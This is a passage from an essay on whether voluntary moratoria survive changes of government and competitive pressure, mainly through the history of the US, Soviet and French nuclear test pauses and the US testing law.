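# Whether voluntary moratoria survive changes of government and competitive pressure

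## What a voluntary moratorium is and how one can end

A voluntary moratorium is a declared suspension of a specific activity by a party that no treaty or court has ordered to stop. It may or may not have an end date, and the party that declared it can also end it. Governments have declared moratoria on nuclear test explosions, on missile tests that destroy satellites and on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for warheads. Biologists have declared them on certain experiments, and AI companies have promised to pause development under conditions they set themselves.

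Such a promise can come under two kinds of pressure. One is a change of government, in which a new leader or ruling party replaces the one that made the promise. For a company, the equivalent is a change of leadership or ownership. The other is competitive pressure, the expected loss of military, commercial or scientific position to a rival that does not hold back. A new leader has to decide whether to keep a promise someone else made, while a leader who sees a rival pulling ahead has to decide whether to keep his own. A moratorium can survive one of these pressures for years and still end soon after the other arises.

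The arms control specialist Simon Cleobury, in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024), defines a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities, such as testing, producing or deploying a weapon. He says it is politically but not legally binding, though most states treat a political commitment much as they would a legal duty. A treaty, by contrast, creates obligations under international law between the states that join it, while a statute is the law of one country, enforced by that country's courts. An informal norm is looser than any of these because it is only a shared expectation that states will refrain from an activity, and it requires no declaration.

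A moratorium can become a norm if enough states keep it for long enough. Cleobury thinks this has happened with nuclear testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, has never entered into force, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The declared moratoria of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council therefore matter more than their legal status suggests. Any of the five could revoke its moratorium at any time, but doing so would cause it more political damage than it would have thirty years ago.

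*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses "unilateral" for any step that a state takes without necessarily demanding the same of others. That definition is broad. In the strict sense, restraint is unilateral when it does not depend on what others do, and it is reciprocal when each party keeps it only while the other does. Many promises that sound unilateral contain an exit clause, a stated condition under which whoever made the promise may resume the activity, and that condition is often about a rival's behaviour.

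These promises normally have no legal force, but there are exceptions. In 1974 France announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the International Court of Justice held that the announcements were legally binding. *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), a set of principles from the UN's International Law Commission, builds on that judgment. A public declaration can create a legal obligation if it shows an intention to be bound, its terms are clear and specific, and the speaker has the authority to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority by virtue of their office. In case of doubt, the obligation is interpreted narrowly.

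A state may not revoke such a declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms the declaration contains about revocation, on how far others have relied on it, and on whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. The obligation rests on the state, so a new government inherits it. The Commission cites a Colombian foreign minister's note of 1952 that conceded some islands to Venezuela. The note was void under Colombian law because the minister had no power to make the concession, but Colombia has not challenged the commitment internationally. A government that wants to remain free to change its policy has good reason to avoid wording that creates such an obligation, which is presumably why Cleobury can describe moratoria in general as revocable at any time.

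### Who can undo which kind of promise

How fast a new government can drop a promise depends a good deal on where its predecessor put it.

A leader's statement is the loosest form of voluntary moratorium. The leader or a successor can withdraw it immediately with another statement. If a successor says nothing about it, nobody outside the government knows whether the promise still holds.

An executive policy is a written instruction to officials, and in the United States its durability depends on its type. The Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016) sets out what an incoming president can reverse and how quickly. He can revoke a predecessor's executive order at once. He can also tell agency heads to withdraw policy statements and guidance, which they can usually do swiftly because few procedures apply. Formal agency rules take longer to repeal. The agency normally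 has to publish the proposed repeal, take public comments (generally for 30 days or more) and give reasons that will stand up in court. Independent agencies' policies are even harder to reverse, since a president probably cannot order those agencies to repeal anything and may have to wait until he can appoint new members.

Presidents do use this power. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy through four presidencies. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office. But signing an order does not guarantee its result. In his first week, Obama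 also signed an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was still open in 2024. This can protect a moratorium, because a president can lift a ban on testing quickly, but someone still has to prepare the test and Congress has to have provided the money.

Legislators can also forbid the use of public money for an activity, and in the United States they often do so in the annual spending acts. *The Legal Framework*, the legal manual of Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that courts presume any change of law in a spending act lasts for one fiscal year unless Congress clearly meant otherwise. Congress has drafted these acts for a single year since 1789, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts*. An opponent of a funding condition therefore may not need to repeal it, and can instead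 wait for it to lapse and block its renewal. Some conditions do last, such as a ban GAO describes on spending money to process certain applications for relief from firearms restrictions, which Congress re-enacted for many years running. An agency may also attach conditions to its grants by its own policy, and a new administration can then lift them about as fast as other guidance.

A law passed by a legislature stands until a majority votes to change it, and an American president cannot repeal one alone. But UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority* states the British rule that no Parliament can pass laws that a future one cannot change, and the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, points out that a clause meant to protect an act from repeal can itself be repealed. A new government with a solid majority can therefore repeal the law in the time it takes to pass a bill, while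 one without a majority may have to keep it for its whole term.

A company's management or board can rewrite its policy whenever they choose, without a legislative vote, unless a contract, a regulator or the company's charter requires them to keep the earlier text. The policy can change under the same chief executive who signed it, so a company's promise can fail without anything comparable to an election.

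### Five ways to end

A moratorium can end in any of these ways:

- A rival breaks it, or does whatever the exit clause named. The Soviet Union gave up a nuclear test pause after the United States tested in February 1987.
- A successor reverses it, by a formal act or by simply resuming.
- Its maker narrows it. "We will not do this" becomes "we will not do this first", or "not unless a competitor is close behind".
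- It expires. That same Soviet pause had an initial end date of 1 January 1986, and Mikhail Gorbachev had to keep renewing it.
- A binding rule replaces it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed.

A moratorium also ends when a binding rule replaces it, because the moratorium is then no longer what holds the activity back. It would be wrong to count this as a failure. Governments often declare a moratorium in order to get a treaty, as Cleobury notes of the test moratoria that preceded the CTBT negotiations. When that works, the activity stays stopped and becomes harder to resume. Ranking moratoria only by how long they lasted would place one that became law after three years below one that continued for twenty with nobody sure whether it still applied.

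Declarations are a poor guide to whether a moratorium will survive. One example is the Russian moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, which Dmitry Stefanovich recounts in an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill. In February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty that banned these missiles on land, and accused Russia of having already violated it. The next day Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy such missiles until American ones appeared in the corresponding region. That September he wrote to several dozen governments about the offer, and in October 2020 Russia said it was ready for mutual inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022. Russia formally ended it in August 2025, after the United States had developed, tested and temporarily deployed such missiles.

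The moratorium formally lasted six and a half years. Stefanovich finds no deployment of any meaningful scale before mid-2025 and thinks the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. But Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024. Stefanovich does not count this as deployment, which he dates to December 2025, in Belarus. He may be right on the wording, since the promise covered deployment but not development or testing. That distinction is still a weak basis for judging the moratorium, and anyone who thinks the promise was meant to keep such missiles from being used in Europe would date its failure to November 2024.

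States can also keep observing limits after the agreement that set them expires. The New START treaty, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Stefanovich judged a month later that both countries still seemed, somewhat informally, to be observing its limits. Conversely, a state can breach a moratorium without renouncing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) records that the State Department has raised concerns in annual reports about Russia's compliance with a nuclear testing moratorium that Russia had not renounced at the time.

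Outsiders need a way to tell whether a party is keeping its promise, which arms controllers call verification. Moratoria rarely provide for it. Cleobury points out that a nuclear explosion or a shattered satellite would be obvious, but secret preparations for a test might not be, and that it is hard to know whether a state has stopped making fissile material.

### Competitive pressure as a game

The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of two rivals who would both be better off if both held back, but who each have reason not to. Suppose that A and B each decide whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. The scores below are illustrative, with A's first, and higher is better.

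| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This can happen even if neither is reckless or hostile. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because it does not change the numbers in the table.

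For mutual restraint to hold, something has to change the payoffs. Suppose that whoever breaks a moratorium first suffers a political penalty of 3 points, while a party that merely follows suffers none. Racing against a rival who holds back now yields 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Any penalty above 2 would make racing first worse than mutual restraint. Racing against a rival who has already started still yields 1, against 0 for holding back alone. Both holding back and both racing are now stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each party expects of the other. Cleobury reports a proposal, based on roughly this logic, that the five permanent members should renew their test moratoria jointly and commit not to be the first to resume. The logic also fits his remark that moratoria lose much of their effect when adversaries do not believe in them. Repeated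 interaction also encourages restraint, since a party that breaks the moratorium can lose the other's restraint later, though this deters less the longer the breach stays hidden.

Real rivals are seldom as evenly placed as A and B. Ronald Reagan turned down a joint test pause in 1985, saying that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and the United States would "not be able to catch up". For a side that believes it is behind, mutual restraint may be worth less than 3, because it preserves the other's lead. Bidgood and Revill conclude from their cases that unilateral initiatives may be more viable once weapons development has levelled off. In the table, that would reduce the payoff of 5 for breaking first. If it falls below 3 for both sides, neither gains by breaking first, and a promise may be enough to maintain restraint.

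### What the famous cases cannot show

Historians and policy analysts notice a moratorium when it collapses in public or leads to a treaty, and much less when an agency quietly lets one lapse or a laboratory keeps one for thirty years without incident. The well-known cases are therefore not a random sample. Nobody has a full list, so a success rate calculated from those cases would mean very little, and it could be either too high or too low. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge the limits of their evidence, which covers three initiatives, all American or Soviet, and they offer general hypotheses rather than findings. In another annex to their study, Rabia Akhtar argues that the pattern may not carry over to India and Pakistan, where unilateral steps have gained time and some predictability without necessarily leading to negotiated agreements.

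A moratorium on something nobody wants to do will last easily. When the United States gave up biological weapons, it had a large nuclear arsenal and, according to Bidgood and Revill, no compelling strategic reason to keep developing them. A state with all the fissile material it needs gives up little by ceasing to make more. Long survival in such cases is evidence that the activity had little value, but only weak evidence that the promise was strong. A moratorium can show restraint only if its maker at some point had both a reason and the means to resume but did not. Outsiders can find this hard to establish. Stefanovich concedes, for example, that a lack of industrial capacity may explain why Russia did not deploy intermediate-range missiles.

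## Two nuclear test pauses that collapsed, 1958–61 and 1985–87

The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped nuclear testing from November 1958 to September 1961, and the Soviet Union stopped alone from August 1985 to February 1987. American and Soviet leaders had the means to resume, and their generals and weapons designers kept giving them reasons to.

The demand for a halt to testing grew out of fear of fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents with commentary (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. By April 1958 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, was asking his advisers whether better weapons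 were worth the country's "moral isolation".

### How three countries stopped in 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It reserved the right to resume if they kept testing. The timing suited the Soviets, who had just completed a series of tests when the Americans were about to begin one (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). President Dwight Eisenhower was angry and went ahead with the American series in the Pacific. He was already thinking of stopping afterwards, so he told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, to add tests to the series.

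Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about who would gain from a pause in testing. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded in March that the United States would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, and the president's science adviser, James Killian, argued that a pause would therefore favour the Americans. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, Donald Quarles, thought a pause would be a military disadvantage that only political gains could outweigh. Lewis Strauss, who had just left the chair of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), opposed it outright. Eisenhower told him that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future."

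That summer Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to study whether outsiders could detect secret tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts would catch atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, 1958). He would then renew the suspension year by year if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was progressing. His staff had also considered nine months. Goodpaster, in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, records the objection that so short a pause would look like a gap until the next American test series was ready.

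The talks were to open on 31 October, and all three countries used the time before then to test. The Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October, and the Americans finished their last series, Hardtack II, just before the deadline. The Soviets tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said on 7 November that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue the suspension for the time being. According to McDonnell, he still hoped the Soviets would stop, and he thought the autumn rush had produced more tests than anyone had had time to think about. The Soviets did not test again that autumn.

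### A pause without inspectors

There were no inspections during the pause. Each side relied on its own instruments and intelligence, and the inspection system was supposed to come later, with a treaty. The lack of inspections mattered most for underground tests. Seismographs record both explosions and earthquakes, and if analysts cannot tell them apart, someone has to visit the site. The number of visits needed therefore depends on how many small earthquakes look like explosions.

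The Geneva scientists had estimated all this from very little data. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, recalled in December 1959 that they had relied largely on a single underground explosion, according to a *Memorandum of Meeting* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that new data from Hardtack II put the detection threshold nearer 20 kilotons than five. The physicist Albert Latter then worked out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In theory, a 100-kiloton bomb could produce the signal of a half-kiloton one. Other scientists could not fault the theory, but they doubted that anyone would dig such a hole. Even a ten-kiloton explosion would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres.

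In July 1959 Killian's successor told Eisenhower that inspectors would have to examine about 1,715 seismic events a year to have more than a negligible chance of detecting even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

Part of the alarm came from a mistake by the Air Force unit that tracked foreign tests. Burr and Montford explain that the unit had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates correctly disputed the figures, but the unit's work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error. By then, American negotiators had spent much of the pause demanding more inspections than the Soviets would accept, partly because of the wrong figures. The belief that cheating would be easy weakened American support for the pause, although nobody had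 evidence that the Soviets were cheating.

### From Eisenhower to Kennedy

In August 1959 the United States extended its test suspension to the end of the year. The Soviet government replied that it would not test as long as the Americans and British did not. That autumn New York governor Nelson Rockefeller, a Republican like Eisenhower, called on television for underground tests to resume, saying that the country could not risk falling behind, as TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the same. At a meeting of senior officials in December, Vice President Richard Nixon said that Eisenhower could hardly announce new tests just after a goodwill tour and shortly before a summit and a trip to the Soviet Union.

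On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the moratorium would expire on 31 December. The United States would then consider itself free to resume testing, but would announce any resumption in advance. From 1 January 1960 it was bound only by this promise to give notice, yet it still did not test weapons. Laboratory-type experiments continued, and in October 1959 Eisenhower had secretly approved a series of explosions, each with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT. McDonnell thinks that experiments of this kind at least violated the spirit of the moratorium.

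France exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. It had never joined the pause, and neither superpower treated the test as a reason to leave. Their negotiators were getting closer to agreement. Two days before the French test, Eisenhower had proposed a treaty banning all tests except small underground ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the outline in March on condition that all sides also stop small underground tests for four or five years, without inspection. Eisenhower agreed to a shorter pause on small tests, against the advice of the Pentagon and the AEC. A summit in Paris in May was to settle the length of that pause and the number of inspections under the treaty. But on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. In July the Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the Americans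 and British wanted twenty.

Eisenhower's officials accepted that he could not commit his successor to a moratorium. But John F. Kennedy had already written to Eisenhower in March 1960, as a Democratic candidate for president, that he would carry out in good faith any moratorium Eisenhower extended beyond his own term. Two days after Kennedy won the election, an AEC commissioner called in a speech for an early return to underground testing. Kennedy instead appointed a senior adviser on disarmament within a week of taking office, and that spring his negotiators offered to accept as few as twelve inspections a year.

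The pause thus survived a change of party when Kennedy took office, though he had no legal obligation to keep it. McDonnell cites the historian Bernard Firestone, who credits bureaucratic inertia as well as Kennedy's support. By January 1961 the United States had not tested for more than two years, and whoever decided to resume would have had to defend that decision publicly.

Kennedy's officials were soon preparing for that decision. In April the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would do them too much political damage. But the CIA's director told Kennedy that detecting a small test would be a "matter of luck". Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote in May that the military argument for testing was more about the growing risk that the Soviets were testing secretly than about what the United States would gain.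 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought new tests would make the weapons stockpile cheaper and more effective.

In June Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna, where Khrushchev threatened Western access to West Berlin and refused to allow more than three inspections a year. On his return Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks and make the Soviets seem responsible. A Gallup poll in July found two-to-one public support for testing, according to the JFK Library. A panel of scientists told Kennedy that there was no urgent need to test, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff attacked this finding. He ordered preparations for tests no earlier than 1962. In early August he told the National Security Council that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem.

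The change of government did test the pause, but only briefly. Kennedy kept Eisenhower's promise for seven months and spent the last two or three looking for a way to end the pause. He might well have ended it himself in 1962 if Khrushchev had not resumed testing first.

### The Soviet resumption

At the end of August 1961, Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. TIME reported that the first explosion came 49 hours later, after Khrushchev had vowed for months not to be the first to resume. By 5 September the Soviets had tested three times. The JFK Library counts 31 tests in three months, while TIME described an American intelligence assessment covering more than 50. The series included the largest nuclear explosion in history, on 30 October, which had a yield of 50 megatons according to Burr and Montford and 58 according to the JFK Library.

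American intelligence agencies assessed the Soviet resumption in a secret estimate of 7 September, now public as the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They believed that the Soviets had been preparing test sites for many months as a contingency and had probably decided in late July to resume testing. They did not know whether the Soviets had also tested secretly during the pause.

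The United States was less prepared than the Soviet Union to resume testing. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September and wanted the first to be larger than the first Soviet one, which he put at 100 kilotons, but the AEC could not arrange that. Its first test, on 15 September, yielded 2.6 kilotons. Scientists learned little from the hurried series that followed because they had not had time to set up proper instruments. Kennedy resumed atmospheric testing on 25 April 1962. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests between them in 1961 and 1962.

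Khrushchev explained his decision to resume testing to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in Moscow that September. On the first day, he said that the West had answered his proposed German peace treaty with threats of war, and that the Soviet Union had carried out less than a third as many tests as the United States, Britain and France together (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, 1961). The next day, he put more weight on the French tests, which the world had tolerated, and on inspection, which he called espionage (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India*, 1961). He was trying to persuade a neutral leader who had just told him that the tests had shocked world opinion, so his reasons need checking against the timing.

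The French tests do not explain well why the Soviet Union resumed testing when it did. France had tested four times by the end of April 1961, and Khrushchev had kept the pause throughout. His government's 1959 pledge depended on the United States and Britain not testing, and neither had. The French tests did give him a grievance that neutral countries could understand, and a reason to doubt the value of a three-power treaty if a NATO member could go on testing outside it.

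Military demand explains the preparations better. According to the American estimate, the most urgent Soviet reason for testing was probably missile defence, along with lighter warheads that used less nuclear material. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart on 8 September that his country had carried out only 70 tests and that the Americans were ahead. The pause had in effect preserved the American lead, as Killian had predicted in 1958, and that prospect had made the pause attractive to him. But military demand had existed for years, so it cannot by itself explain why the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961.

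The Berlin crisis probably explains why Khrushchev resumed testing when he did. According to the estimate, he had tried an air show, a halt to troop reductions and a larger defence budget that summer without winning concessions over the city, and nuclear tests were a stronger signal. The estimate also reported that Soviet leaders had expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame, while Kennedy's officials hoped the Soviets would. For some months, then, the pause held in large part because each side feared being the one to break it, and the Berlin crisis made Khrushchev willing to accept the blame. This explanation is an inference by his adversaries, written within a week of the first explosion and without access to what Soviet leaders said among themselves, but it fits the known dates better than anything Khrushchev told Nehru.

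McDonnell puts more weight on verification, arguing that American support for the moratorium was failing before Vienna because officials no longer believed they could detect cheating. That explains why Kennedy was preparing to leave the moratorium, but it is less helpful in explaining why Khrushchev left first, since he had rejected the inspections and American secrecy was not his main complaint.

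### What the collapse led to

On 3 September 1961, two days after the first Soviet explosion, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which each country would monitor with its own equipment. Khrushchev refused. The idea nevertheless became the basis of the 1963 treaty because it avoided the dispute over inspections that had blocked other proposals. Atmospheric explosions are hard to hide, so a ban on them doesn't require inspectors.

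Both sides first tried again for a complete ban. By 1962, better American research had shown that fewer earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Air Force had claimed, and the Americans reduced their demand to between eight and ten inspections a year. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which suggests that he would not have agreed to any number the Americans could accept.

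The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a stronger interest in an agreement, and in June 1963 Kennedy publicly called for an end to the Cold War. Negotiators in Moscow then took twelve days to agree on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which was signed on 5 August 1963 and prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, after the Joint Chiefs had obtained assurances about continued testing and better monitoring.

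The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was binding, unlike the moratorium, but it allowed underground tests, which the moratorium had also stopped. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers go on developing weapons. It did eliminate most of the fallout from testing, although France and China refused to sign and between them carried out more than 70 further atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

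### Gorbachev's pause, 1985–87

Twenty-two years later, Mikhail Gorbachev tried to revive the complete halt by stopping Soviet tests first. Less than five months after taking office, he announced that testing would stop on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The pause would last until the end of the year and would continue if the United States joined.

Ronald Reagan did not join the Soviet pause. Besides his objection that the Americans could not catch up, his administration argued that a country relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence had to test them to keep them reliable. It also wanted better verification of the test limits the two countries had negotiated in the 1970s before it would discuss a ban. Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada. The argument about catching up weakened as the Americans continued testing. The reliability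 argument did not depend on what the Soviets did, so extending their pause could not have answered it.

Gorbachev extended the Soviet pause anyway. In January 1986 he added three months, and in March he said the pause would last until the next American test. When that test came in April, his government declared itself free to resume. But after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, he renewed the pause in May until August, and in August until the end of the year. The United States carried out roughly two dozen tests during the Soviet pause, so for most of its length the restraint was strictly unilateral, even though Gorbachev attached conditions to it.

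Gorbachev also let Americans operate monitoring equipment near a Soviet test site, which Khrushchev had regarded as spying and Eisenhower and Kennedy had failed to secure. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismographs near the two countries' main test sites. By July American scientists were recording from stations around the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. They had no Soviet tests to record, so their data could not show how well the stations would detect a secret test. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to suspend all but the smallest American tests for a year if the Soviets did the same. House leaders dropped the provision in October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

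Gorbachev had little to show at home for the moratorium. His commanders and weapons designers had watched the Americans test for more than a year while their own programmes were on hold, and each extension made it harder to argue that the next one would change Reagan's mind. In December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The Americans tested on 3 February, and the Soviets followed on 26 February. The influence of military pressure on the decision is harder to establish than in Kennedy's case, because Kennedy's meetings left a large declassified record. The stations near Semipalatinsk kept operating after the pause ended, although the Soviets had the Americans switch them off during tests. A reciprocal halt did not come until the early 1990s.

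No new leader repudiated either pause. Khrushchev, whose government had announced the Soviet halt of 1958, ended it in 1961, while Kennedy, the only new leader, was still keeping the promise he had inherited. Gorbachev ended his own pause after nearly nineteen months, having failed to get the United States to stop testing in return, which was all he had asked for. Competition wore down both promises, but at very different speeds. Khrushchev resumed testing while his main rivals were still observing the pause, whereas Gorbachev held out for a year and a half as the United States kept testing.

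## The nuclear test moratoria since 1992 in the United States, France and India

The United States last set off a nuclear explosion in September 1992. Its moratorium has lasted through six changes of president, each of which also changed the party in the White House, and for most of that time no law has required it. France stopped testing in the same year, but its next president announced within a month of taking office that it would resume testing. India declared its moratorium in May 1998, just after a new government had carried out nuclear tests, and governments led by both main parties have kept it since.

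### How Congress stopped the tests

The Soviet Union began a new moratorium in October 1990, which Russia continued, and France began one in April 1992, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2010), a report for the US Congress. The United States planned to keep testing, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush's White House announced plans for several explosions over the following years, according to *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025). David Cortright led one of the groups that campaigned for a test ban in the 1980s, and he gives the campaign much of the credit for what Congress did next. But the House had already voted in 1986, 1987 and 1988 to cut off money for most tests, and the Senate had refused each time. Mike Kopetski, an Oregon congressman who had joined the protests in Nevada, thought the Soviet collapse had "really forced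 the deciding votes".

On 4 June 1992 the House backed Kopetski's proposal for a one-year moratorium by 237 votes to 167. The pause would end early if the president certified that a former Soviet republic had conducted a nuclear test, according to *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*, a record of the vote by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. In a *Statement of Administration Policy* on a spending bill with a similar clause, the White House objected that a pause would delay safety improvements to warheads.

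Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana pressed this safety argument hardest, telling the Senate that most American warheads lacked explosives that resist accidental detonation and plutonium cores that can survive a fuel fire. He entered into the record a list of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons, and said that all but one of the four or five tests planned for the year were for safety.

Three senators, the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell, answered him by letting some safety tests go ahead. The Congressional Record has the text of their amendment as Hatfield introduced it on 3 August:

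- The United States would not test before 1 July 1993.
- From then until 30 September 1996 it could carry out up to 15 tests, with no more than five in any yearly reporting period. The president had to send Congress a report first, and Congress had 90 days to block it.
- The tests were for warheads fitted with modern safety features. In each period the president could use one for checking a weapon's reliability and give one to Britain, which tested in Nevada.
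- After 30 September 1996 there would be no more underground tests.

The Senate passed the amendment that day by 68 votes to 26. Seventeen Republicans voted for it despite a veto threat, the Los Angeles Times reported in *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

The text introduced on 3 August contained no exception for foreign tests. The version the Senate voted on, as summarised in the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*, had an exception for tests by the former Soviet states. The final law extended it to a test by any foreign state. Thomas Graham, a senior arms control official at the time, says in his memoir *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* that the sponsors widened the exception as a concession to the White House, which hoped that China would test and so free the United States to continue testing.

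The House accepted the Senate's terms by 224 votes to 151. That was just under 60 per cent of the members who voted, short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so Bush might have won a veto fight. Cortright says Bush faced a veto-proof majority, but only the Senate had one. Bush signed because the sponsors had attached the ban to a bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, a state he needed in the November election, according to a senior Republican quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*.

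In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) called the testing provision "highly objectionable". He complained that it would make American testing depend on another country's actions. He promised to seek a new law that allowed a modest number of tests, but lost the election to Bill Clinton a month later.

### What the law forbids now

The ban is still law. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025) prohibits underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". Once one does, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted." The text doesn't require anyone to certify the foreign test, and it has no provision for reinstating the ban afterwards.

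France's last test, in January 1996, and China's, in July 1996, did not end the American ban because they came before its permanent part took effect. India tested on 11 May 1998, less than twenty months after that part took effect, and on a plain reading the ban ended that day. Pakistan tested later the same month, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The American pause has rested on presidential policy since 1998, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) accordingly describes it as voluntary.

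Congress restated the clause in its annual defence act in December 2025 and moved it to another part of the code. The same sentence appears in the notes to the U.S. Code (2018), which quote the law as it stood before a revision in 2013. The president had already had the power to test since 1998, so the act gave him no new power, although the Washington Times (2025) reported that it would authorise the Pentagon to resume underground tests and end the moratorium.

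Some legal limits remain. The 1963 treaty still allows only underground tests, and a 1974 treaty caps those at 150 kilotons. Congress also forbids spending on the capability to test in the atmosphere. The United States has signed the CTBT but has not ratified it. A country in that position is generally expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can free itself by making clear that it will not ratify. A president who wants an underground test below 150 kilotons therefore doesn't need Congress to repeal anything, but does need money and a prepared site.

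The clause Bush disliked has left his successors free to test. If Congress had kept the wording of 3 August, the ban would still bind them.

### From Clinton to Biden

Clinton had to decide by the summer of 1993 whether to use the 15 tests the law allowed. Graham, then acting head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalls that every other national security agency at first wanted to conduct them. The agencies had trouble explaining what the tests were for. Most were meant to validate new safety devices, which would have cost about $6 billion to install and which the armed forces had no interest in buying.

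Graham argued that testing would damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he considered more valuable. Most countries have given up nuclear weapons under the treaty, and in 1995 its members were to decide whether to extend it permanently. The countries without nuclear weapons regarded a test ban as part of the bargain. If the United States resumed testing, Graham expected Russia and France to follow, and he thought the extension would probably fail.

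The Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, whose department builds the warheads, asked for two weeks to study the question. She came back with two experts from the weapons laboratories, who told the cabinet members that the stockpile would stay safe and reliable for at least ten years even if nobody did anything, and that they were confident they could solve later problems without tests. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would want tests only if O'Leary told him he needed them. The Secretaries of State and Defense still favoured the 15 tests, so the question went to Clinton.

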